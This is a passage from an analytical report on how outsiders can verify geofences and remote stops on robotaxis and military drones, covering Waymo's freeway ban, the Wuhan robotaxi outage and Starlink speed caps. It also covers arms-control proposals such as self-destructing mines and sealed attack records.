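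Reports of immobilised cars are more useful for emergencies. Each month the company must list when and where its cars stopped, for how many minutes, and how someone removed them. It must also state whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other. However, the company wouldn't have to report a car that sat in a closed street for 20 minutes and then drove away by itself, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

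The company gives these locations to four decimal places of latitude and longitude. In San Francisco, one unit in the fourth place is about 11 metres north to south and 9 metres east to west. That is precise enough to identify the block a car was on, but not always which side of the street, which matters when the street is the boundary.

Police officers can supply evidence that doesn't come from the company. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which records the car's number plate and the time and place. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. A notice helps if a car drives past a barrier or ignores an officer's signals, but it may not help if the car stays in an area named in a message, because the duty to respond to the message is the company's.

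A credible video posted online can be enough for the DMV to request information from the company. The DMV can then ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, so one bystander's video can lead to a list of cases that nobody outside the company saw. The DMV could also request the track of every car near an emergency, although the testing rules set no minimum period for keeping tracks. Anyone else outside the company may get only a redacted copy of the company's answer through a public records request.

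### San Francisco's waterfront in July and October

The statute defines an emergency as a sudden and unexpected event. A fireworks show is planned, so San Francisco's restrictions for such events were probably separate from the new message system. The city had already used geofencing for other large events, including the Outside Lands music festival.

More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, despite a geofence intended to manage the traffic. City buses got stuck in the same congestion, and some robotaxis reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks had trouble reaching the stalled vehicles, and some removals took three to four hours.

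This shows that the geofence didn't prevent gridlock, but it doesn't show that any car crossed the boundary. The cars may have obeyed the geofence and collected just outside it, where passengers still wanted to get in and out, or some may have entered the area and then stalled. These explanations call for different remedies, since the first suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place and the second that the cars or their company ignored it. Comparing the tow trucks' pick-up locations with a map of the geofence would provide strong evidence of which happened.

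More than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours; KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week* includes a photograph of some of them. These cars might not count as immobilised under the DMV's definition, because a parking area isn't an active travel lane. The monthly reports would not have included them anyway, because the duty to file those reports begins 120 days after the rules take effect, so on 26 August at the earliest.

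Later in July, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for stricter rules. He also cited a power cut in December 2025, when robotaxis stopped in intersections. He wanted companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, to change routes and service in real time during emergencies, to share live operational data with the city, and to show through testing that their cars can handle large public events.

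Live data would be the most useful of these for checking whether cars obey a geofence. The city could see within seconds that a car had entered a restricted area and compare its reported position with traffic camera footage. A test before the event would give evidence that the geofence works, but testers can't easily recreate the conditions. For example, a car that finds its way out of a street fair with 5,000 visitors may still stall in a crowd of 100,000.

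In October, the city geofenced Fleet Week, an annual event with ship tours and an air show, for the first time. KQED reports that officials based the decision on "lessons learned" from 4 July. The restrictions applied to Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, they ran from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday. They covered part of the northern waterfront and all of the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge.

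Both articles describe the plan, so they are not evidence that the cars followed it. They also leave some doubt about what the plan prohibited. CBS News writes that robotaxis "will not be able to enter the area", but also that the boundaries apply to "pick-ups and drop-offs". An empty robotaxi that took a short cut through the area would break a ban on entry but not a ban on pick-ups and drop-offs. A bystander who filmed it would need to see the exact instruction to the companies to tell whether the car had violated it.

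If the ban covered entry, bystanders could have checked it fairly well. Suppose volunteers film a quarter of the streets that lead into the area, and each car that breaks the ban enters by a random street. If 20 cars enter, the chance that the volunteers miss them all is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If only three enter, the chance is 0.75³, or about 42%. A weekend of filming would therefore probably reveal a geofence that didn't work at all, but could easily miss a few cars.

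### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger whose car sped up through one of these construction zones while police chased it.

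Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280 the next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it down. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

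On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, for both testing and passenger service. The order became public six days later. A DMV spokesman called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV's testing rules use this term for a condition substantially likely to lead to severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The DMV could therefore issue the order as a precaution, before establishing why the cars had entered the closures.

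Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets too, but said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. It hasn't said how long the suspension will last. It pointed out that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, which doesn't contradict the DMV's complaint about where the cars went. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with its own recall report.

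According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened "despite a prior restriction" and after corrective action over the May incidents, but the report doesn't explain what the restriction was. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and Engadget both describe the May pause as Waymo's decision. The DMV may have meant that pause, or it may have placed an earlier restriction on Waymo's permit without publicizing it.

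The answer affects how far the DMV's supervision can be trusted. If the DMV restricted Waymo in May and lifted the restriction in July, it presumably accepted evidence for a repair that proved inadequate. If Waymo stopped and restarted on its own, the DMV may never have assessed the repair. If some restriction was still in force on 5 November, the cars may have broken a specific order as well as driving badly. A dated copy of the permit and its amendments should show which of these happened.

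### Limits on a map and limits on the road

Before the order, Waymo's cars could use freeways except for closed sections. Now they have to stay off freeways altogether. This limit is much simpler to obey because freeways are on the car's map, so the software can plan every route without them and the car doesn't have to recognise anything on the road.

A freeway ban is also much simpler to check. Anyone who films a Waymo moving on a California freeway with an empty driver's seat has strong evidence of a violation, without needing company records. Freeways have so many other drivers that a few weeks without such a video is fairly good evidence that Waymo is obeying the ban. The lack of videos doesn't show whether the limit is in the cars or in Waymo's dispatch servers, but an outsider who only wants to know whether the cars stay off freeways doesn't need that information.

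A bystander needs to look at the driver's seat, since a Waymo with a person at the wheel may be there legitimately. The order also doesn't cover the stretches of US 101 that run along ordinary San Francisco streets, including Van Ness Avenue and Lombard Street.

A construction closure is different because it may last only one night. To prove that a car entered one, an outsider has to know where the car was and exactly where the closure was at that moment. A published schedule isn't enough, because the crew may have started late or moved the cones. The best evidence usually comes from someone who was there, such as a construction worker, a police officer or a passenger.

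A car can learn about a closure by recognising the cones, signs and lights itself, or by receiving a warning from the road authority, the company or another car. In the Burlingame incident, all three cars apparently failed to respond properly to what was in front of them. If they arrived one after another, the later cars could also have been warned after the first one's mistake. Waymo's records should show when each car entered and whether anyone tried to redirect the later ones.

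Emergency geofencing messages are meant to provide such warnings, and they would suit a fixed closure. They wouldn't have helped with the traffic break, because it was moving. At 15 metres per second, the Highway Patrol cars would travel 1.8 kilometres in the two minutes that Waymo has to respond to a message. A robotaxi has to recognise a traffic break by itself and stay behind it.

### Evidence for lifting the ban

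The DMV says the ban will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, and the DMV will review that evidence. The DMV hasn't published a required number of tests or a maximum failure rate, and its rules for testing permits don't set either. Under those rules, a company can submit data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

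The most important figures would be how many closures the cars have met since the repair and how many they entered. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, but these are now on surface streets, where a car never meets a freeway closure. Suppose the cars used to enter one in every 500 freeway closures they met, and Waymo claims to have reduced this to less than one in 5,000. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 15,000 closures without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. If its test cars met 100 closures a night, this would take five months. After three nights without a failure, Waymo could claim only that the rate was probably below 1%, which would be no evidence of improvement because the old rate was 0.2%.

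Verifiers should count closures rather than cars. The three cars near Burlingame probably had the same software and saw much the same cones, so their failures were closer to one failure than three. Likewise, 50 cars that correctly avoid one well-marked closure provide little more evidence than a single car.

Because the order also bans driverless testing, Waymo has to collect road data in California with someone at the wheel, or use simulations, test tracks and roads in other states. A driver who sees the car heading for a row of cones will take over, and nobody can then be sure whether the car would have stopped. The DMV's testing rules partly address this by requiring the company to report any takeover caused by a system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. But the company decides whether the driver was responding to a failure or just being cautious.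 The DMV could ask for video of every takeover near a closure and make that judgement itself.

It could also arrange tests that Waymo can't prepare for. A road crew could set out cones in several unfamiliar layouts on a closed stretch of road, and the Highway Patrol could conduct a traffic break there. A few dozen tests wouldn't prove that the failure rate is low, but they could quickly reveal a repair that works only for closures Waymo's cars have already encountered.

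## Reports of remote stops in practice

Few companies publish tests of their remote stops, so most of the public evidence comes from incidents. In its bus test, Ruter found a channel that could in theory stop a bus. In other cases vehicles did stop, either because a whole fleet failed at once or because someone apparently disabled them on purpose. The people who report these incidents often have a stake in them, and it can be hard to tell whether a vehicle stopped because of a command or a breakdown.

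### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and at least 63 had to be retrieved manually, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that over a thousand cars were stranded and 60 were removed, and that most of the cars moved again after a few minutes.

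City agencies and numerous videos confirm that the cars stalled, but the explanation comes from Waymo. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

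A backlog like this can grow quickly. If cars send 50 requests a minute and the staff can answer 40, then 300 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a new one will wait seven and a half minutes. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because the company declined to tell city supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

Lost connections may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a signal can't send a request for help. Waymo's account doesn't mention this.

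Whatever the cause, many of the cars were not in a minimal risk condition in any useful sense. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says the engineering standard that defines the term should set a minimum for what counts. He writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation that still relies on a person as a fallback. He also notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

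The 1,500 stalls are not evidence that a commanded stop would work, because the cars did not stop on command. Waymo's later actions are more relevant. A little after 7 p.m., a spokesperson told Mission Local (2025) that the company had suspended its service. Waymo says it directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

That instruction was close to a fleet-wide remote stop, and it supports the claim that Waymo has a channel for sending one. It is weaker evidence that the stop works, because Waymo hasn't said how many cars carried out the instruction or how long they took. At a hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

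### Waiting for someone to answer

When a police officer or firefighter wants a robotaxi moved or stopped, they often have to reach the company by phone. Jalopnik, citing a *Wired* report on a private meeting between emergency officials and the federal road safety agency, says it took up to three minutes to get through in some cases. In one San Francisco case, the caller waited 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line. SFCTA's account of the March hearing also mentions a response time of almost an hour, probably in the same case. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests during the power cut had delayed its hotline responses.

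A robotaxi at 10 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in three minutes and nearly 32 kilometres in 53 minutes. These waits preceded California's 30-second rule, which should help but limits only the time until someone picks up. An employee could answer in 10 seconds, take another five minutes to identify the car, and still comply with the rule. To judge the remote stop, an outsider needs to know the time from the officer's call until the car stops.

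The people who were kept waiting reported the waiting times, and the published accounts don't include how many calls Waymo answered promptly. The accounts therefore show that the human part of a remote stop can fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. The failures are also likely to happen during the emergencies in which officials most need a stop. During the power cut, people called the city's emergency number to report frozen robotaxis, which tied up lines that others needed.

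### The Wuhan failure

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that robotaxis had stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Some stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, where passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

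A traffic officer said in a video that the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan affected at least 100 cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard, adds that Reuters verified footage of stalled cars on busy roads. Other counts range from dozens to more than 100. Baidu had about 400 cars in the city, so roughly a quarter of the fleet may have stopped.

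Police reported no injuries, but TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) says that other vehicles were involved in several rear-end collisions and that the SOS buttons in the cars failed. At least one passenger did get through, after waiting ten minutes for staff when the screen had said five. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

The police gave the cause as a "system failure", which could mean almost anything. Two more specific explanations have since appeared, with very different implications for remote stops.

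One possible explanation for the Wuhan outage is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as they were programmed to. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states this as fact but gives no source. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* offers some support, reporting that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue" and that a professor at Tongji University also suspected a communication breakdown. But the message may have been a standard one that plays after any fault.

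The other explanation is that Baidu's own engineers stopped the cars. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary investigation found that the engineers had, without authorisation, ordered the moving cars to halt to collect data.

If the engineers' command caused the stoppage, the Wuhan incident is the best evidence in this section that a remote stop can work on many cars at once. It would also show that neither the cars nor anyone at Baidu prevented a dangerous stop on a ring road. If the link failed instead, the incident shows that the fallback for a lost link took effect, but not whether a command would have worked.

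Investigators could probably distinguish a stop command from a lost link by checking the logs. A command would appear in the server's records and reach the cars just before they braked. After a lost link, each car would stop a fixed time after its last contact, and its log would show no stop command. NOWnews reported that a final report was due by the end of May, and that a Wuhan transport official had promised to publish the findings. In September, however, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the repair.

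By then, users had been hailing the cars again in some outer districts of Wuhan for about a month. Without knowing what Baidu changed, a passenger can't tell whether the cars that returned still have the fault.

### Harvesters in Chechnya and a Cybertruck

In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia. When the thieves tried to use the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

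CNN's account of the lock came from an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. He said the machines' GPS showed where they were, which suggests that their data link still worked. If he was right, the case supports the claims that a remote lock was present and worked. But the lock kept parked machines from starting, which is easier than safely stopping a moving one, and it didn't prevent the theft. He also said the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts. They were looking for a way around the lock, he said, and a lock has to withstand years of such attempts by whoever has the machine.

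The evidence is much weaker for a remote stop of the Tesla Cybertruck that belonged to Ramzan Kadyrov, Chechnya's leader. In August 2024, Kadyrov showed off the truck with a machine gun mounted on it and thanked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, for it. Musk denied giving it to him. A month later, Kadyrov claimed that Musk had disabled the truck remotely and that it had to be towed.

No independent examination of the truck is publicly known, and it may simply have broken down. Kadyrov had an audience for a story about betrayal by an American billionaire, and Tesla had no obvious reason to advertise that it could disable customers' cars. Tesla's server records could help settle the question, as could the truck's own log if an outsider could copy it. Without such records, the claim is very weak evidence of a remote stop.

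### Control through the network

A company can restrict a vehicle without controlling its motors or software by cutting off its internet connection. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have mounted terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on drones so that a distant pilot can see and steer. If SpaceX stops serving a terminal, the pilot loses that connection.

At the end of January 2026, after Russian drones had used Starlink, which Russia was not supposed to have, in attacks, SpaceX began cutting off terminals in Ukraine that moved too fast. The Insider gives the threshold as 90 kilometres per hour, while The Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions* gives 75. The speed limit was a stopgap, because it also cut off Ukrainian drones that exceeded it. SpaceX and Ukraine then introduced a list of registered terminals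 and disconnected the rest.

The evidence that this worked is unusually good because both sides said the terminals had stopped working, though they disagreed about the military effect. Ukraine's defence minister said the Russian terminals were blocked, and TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* (2026) describes complaints from Russian military bloggers. blue News (2026) reproduces a post saying that Russia's defence ministry acknowledged the terminals had been off for two weeks, though the ministry claimed this hadn't affected its drone operations.

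On 13 and 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that a similar limit cut off Starshield, the military version of Starlink, above about 160 kilometres per hour. They had received no warning. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at over 400 kilometres per hour, but WSVN's *Ukraine’s defense ministry says access to Starshield has been restored*, a CNN report, quotes a source in the Donetsk region who still saw the limit that morning. By 13 November the limit was back along the entire front, President Volodymyr Zelensky said in UNN's *After the latest Starshield outages, the speed restriction remains in place* (2026).

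Ukraine could confirm that the limit existed by flying faster and watching the connection, but it could not tell who had imposed it. *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports conflicting accounts. Reuters' sources said the order came from the White House, and the Wall Street Journal's said it came from Musk. Musk said only the US military or the president could authorise such limits, and President Trump denied responsibility.

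The limit was in the network, so the drones didn't have to change between 12 October, when fast flights were possible, and 14 October, when they weren't. Inspection and attestation of the drones would have missed it. An outsider can verify a limit like this only by continuing to measure the service or by auditing the company that runs it.

However, a vehicle can keep moving after its link is cut. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning* quotes a Ukrainian corps whose drones lost their connections for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour but "kept moving". They would have flown roughly 300 to 670 metres in that time. A drone that can navigate by itself may even complete its mission.

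A vehicle that loses one connection may also have another. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) says drones that lose Starlink near the Russian border switch to other methods, including mobile networks with Russian SIM cards. Control through the network is therefore most reliable when the vehicle needs a connection to move and can't get one from another provider.

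### What should a vehicle do when its link fails?

A jammer can halt a vehicle designed to stop when it loses its connection, or block a stop command to one designed to keep driving. The vehicle usually can't distinguish jamming from a tunnel or a power cut, so the designer has to choose between stopping and continuing without knowing what will break the connection.

The main argument for halting when the link is lost is that it makes a remote stop hard to evade. A thief or dishonest operator who unplugs the antenna gains only the distance the vehicle travels before it detects the lost link and brakes to a stop. At 15 metres per second, with a 10-second timer and the braking used in the earlier buffer example, that distance is 150 + 22.5 = 172.5 metres. Halting is also easy to test, and it suits vehicles that depend on remote staff to resolve difficult situations, because the staff cannot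 help without a link.

The argument for letting a vehicle keep driving after it loses its link is that a halted vehicle can be dangerous and links tend to fail for many vehicles at once. If the lost-link explanation for Wuhan is correct, a rule meant to make each car safe left passengers stranded on a ring road. An earthquake or a large fire could bring down the mobile network at the same time as ambulances need the streets. ifeng reports that a draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, favors this approach. It requires the car's own system to choose a reasonable response when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, without handing the problem to remote staff.

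The better default therefore depends partly on whom the designer distrusts. Halting protects against the person who has the vehicle, while continuing protects against outsiders who want to stop it.

A compromise is to give the vehicle a permission that expires unless the operator keeps renewing it by radio. If the link drops, the car could continue to a place where it won't block anyone and stop there before the permission expires. A longer permission gives the car more time to reach such a place, but it also lets someone who cuts the link drive farther. With a five-minute limit, they can drive another 4.5 kilometres at 15 metres per second.

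A shorter limit causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 loses its link for more than 10 seconds once every 20 hours of driving, but for more than five minutes only once every 2,000 hours. A 10-second limit would cause 50 stops an hour across the fleet, while a five-minute limit would cause one every two hours.

For a robotaxi, a time limit of a few minutes is probably better than either extreme. A delivery robot moving at walking pace along a pavement could reasonably stop at once, because it will rarely endanger anyone by standing still. No time limit solves the parking problem in a citywide outage, though, when a thousand cars may look for parking in the same few minutes. An inspector can ask the company to show on a map where those cars would go.

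Redundant networks make accidental loss of connection less likely, but they don't help when cars are waiting for remote staff to respond. In San Francisco, a car whose request was in Waymo's queue was stuck even if its radio link worked. An attacker might strand cars the same way without a jammer, by causing enough confusion on the streets to overwhelm the remote staff. A regulator who tests the lost-link rule should therefore also test what the cars do when the link works but nobody answers.

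## Military vehicles and agreements between states

A regulator can order a robotaxi company to show what its cars do when they get no response, but a government can't order a rival's army to do the same. It can watch the army's vehicles from outside or inspect them under an agreement, but the rival will agree only to inspections that don't reveal too much.

A military vehicle's geofence is often secret. California can require a company to list the roads its autonomous cars will use because disclosing them does little harm. But if an army published an armed drone's geofence, its enemy could park missile launchers a kilometre outside it. The drone's software is at least as sensitive, because knowing how the drone navigates makes it easier to jam or spoof.

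### What a visiting inspector can measure

Arms-control inspectors have dealt with secretive states by taking physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. Inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. The paper argues that no comparable measurement can reveal what harm an AI system will do. Geofences present a similar difficulty because physically identical drones can have different boundaries, or none.

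Inspectors also have little time. Short-notice visits under the INF Treaty lasted up to 24 hours and could be extended by eight. That is long enough to compare a drone's software with a reference copy, but not to analyse what the software does. The host can load different software after the inspectors leave. Inspectors who spend two days at a base four times a year would not see the software on the other 357 days.

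Governments may not use the inspection rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever carried one out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large barriers to inspecting military factories.

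A limit along a shared border is easier to verify. If two states agree to keep armed drones 10 kilometres back from the border, each can watch the other's strip with its own radar and gather evidence of whether the drones stayed out, at least where the radar can detect them.

### Limits on area and time

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons operate. A commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets has to foresee what it will encounter. That gets harder the longer the weapon stays out and the farther it goes, because a road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees three hours later.

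The US Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires designers to make a weapon complete its attacks within a period and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration, since both depend on the commander's intentions. The department also judges its own compliance. A rival can read the directive but can't learn from it where any particular weapon will stop. The department can also rewrite the directive without consulting anyone abroad.

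The main international talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which it describes as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. Under the December 2025 draft, states should:

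- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a system can make by itself;
- confine it to a "defined perimeter";
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- ensure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

These measures leave states a lot of freedom. A defined perimeter could enclose a whole province. The third measure prevents a weapon from redrawing its own boundary, but an officer could still redraw it at any time. A weapon with a self-destruct timer and no remote stop would satisfy the last measure.

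The draft also does not provide for outside inspection. Each state reviews its own weapons and any significant modifications to them, and investigates its own incidents. States may voluntarily exchange information about how they conduct reviews. A state could therefore follow every measure in the draft without giving other states any evidence that it had done so.

### The 2026 meetings

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on changes. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC (2026) had supported in a working paper the month before. Losing traceability matters most for verification,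 because investigators need a usable record from the weapon to reconstruct an attack.

Human Rights Watch doesn't list the limits on area and duration among the cuts. However, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says a campaign group thought the measures to protect civilians had been weakened. The December draft therefore can't be relied on to show the adopted wording.

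Some governments also indicated that they would share little with others. In an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide how to exercise human control over its weapons.

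By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were members of the convention, a majority of its 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, which gives every member an effective veto, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out.

The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

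The experts could still add provisions for verification. Recent work by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, mostly helps states decide what the law requires. A meeting page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes a UNIDIR field manual and workshops where delegates work out how the law applies to realistic scenarios. This could help a state choose a sensible boundary, but a rival would still need some way to check it.

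### Mines that disable themselves

The same convention already has a rule for weapons that switch themselves off. Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, applies it to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. Manufacturers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up mechanism, so that no more than 0.1% still work as mines after 120 days.

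The back-up is usually a battery that runs down. In a mine with an electrical fuse, a dead battery prevents the mine from destroying itself, but also from going off when someone steps on it. Sharing a component between two safety systems helps here, because one common failure of the first system triggers the second, although it would undermine the drone calculation in the section on certification.

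By the 3/n rule, testing about 30 mines would support the 10% limit with 95% confidence if all of them self-destruct on time. Supporting the limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 mines and a four-month wait. Testers could save effort by checking the back-up separately. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in one of every 100 of those and still meet the second limit. About 300 tests without a failure would support that rate.

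The protocol doesn't give any outside body the right to carry out these tests or visit a factory. States report each year on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and an expert group discusses matters arising from them, according to a UNODA document. The figures therefore rest on tests by manufacturers and the states' own armed forces. Like California's phrase "designed to be incapable", the figures apply to the design, so a minefield in which 15% of the mines failed to self-destruct wouldn't by itself prove a breach.

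Clearance after a war provides some independent evidence. In 2002, the US General Accounting Office reported that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found more than a thousand American mines that had failed to self-destruct. They were left from the 1991 Gulf War, which took place before the protocol existed. US forces used roughly 118,000 mines in that war, so the count is well within a 10% limit. But it covers only one sector, and the failure rate there depends on how many mines landed in it. The count is also weak evidence on the stricter limit, because a mine that failed to self-destruct may have had a dead battery. Someone would have had to test each mine before destroying it to know whether its battery was dead.

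Mines are easier to verify than autonomous vehicles. A simple mine receives no updates, so a test of 3,000 from one batch is good evidence about the rest for years. An army could update the time limit on 3,000 drones in an afternoon, and earlier tests of that limit would no longer apply.

### Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to check a weapon's use without inspecting its software. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. Their treaty would ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, but allow remotely controlled ones.

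They accept that inspectors can't realistically show that a weapon has no hidden autonomous mode. Turning one on might take only a software switch. They therefore propose keeping evidence of each attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, codes identifying the operator and commander, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A "glass box", a monitoring device whose design is public, stores a hash of this record and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
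3. The console's box sends the hash and time to a second box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to copy the hashes and check the boxes.
5. If there is enough evidence of an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and compares it with the hash.

Suppose a missile hits a village at 14:20, and the state later produces a record of an operator's command at 14:19. If the hash matches, the state didn't invent or edit the record after the complaint. The box on the weapon can also show that the weapon was in contact with the operator's console and that the command came before the shot.

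A matching hash doesn't prove that a person made a real decision, because the operator may have approved every target the computer suggested without looking closely. Gubrud and Altmann also acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. The state could also have falsified the record before sealing it, and convincing fake video has become much easier to make since 2013.

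Gubrud and Altmann's proposal would also reveal slightly more than they suggest. Each hash comes with a time, so someone who stole the database of hashes could count the attacks and see when they happened, although Gubrud and Altmann write that it would contain only "strings of gibberish". They want states to be able to disclose selected details, which would require the console to hash each part of the record separately. It should also add a random number to short entries such as positions, because a rival could otherwise hash every likely position until one matched.

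The same method could verify a geofence. Before each launch, the state would seal the boundary and the time when the weapon must stop. If a drone with a 09:00 limit hits a depot at 10:30, five kilometres outside its boundary, the victim knows where and when the strike happened without the drone's log. Once the state discloses the sealed limits, anyone can see that the drone broke them. The system must accept only one sealed boundary per launch, or the state could seal several and disclose whichever one fits.

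None of this is strong evidence about future operations. A state with matching records for 500 attacks could at any time remove the geofence, take the boxes off its drones or use drones it never registered. It could also refuse to disclose a record, and the treaty organisation could report the refusal. That might deter a state that cares about its reputation, but it would matter less to one that expects to win the war before the report has any effect.

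### Can a state hide the change?

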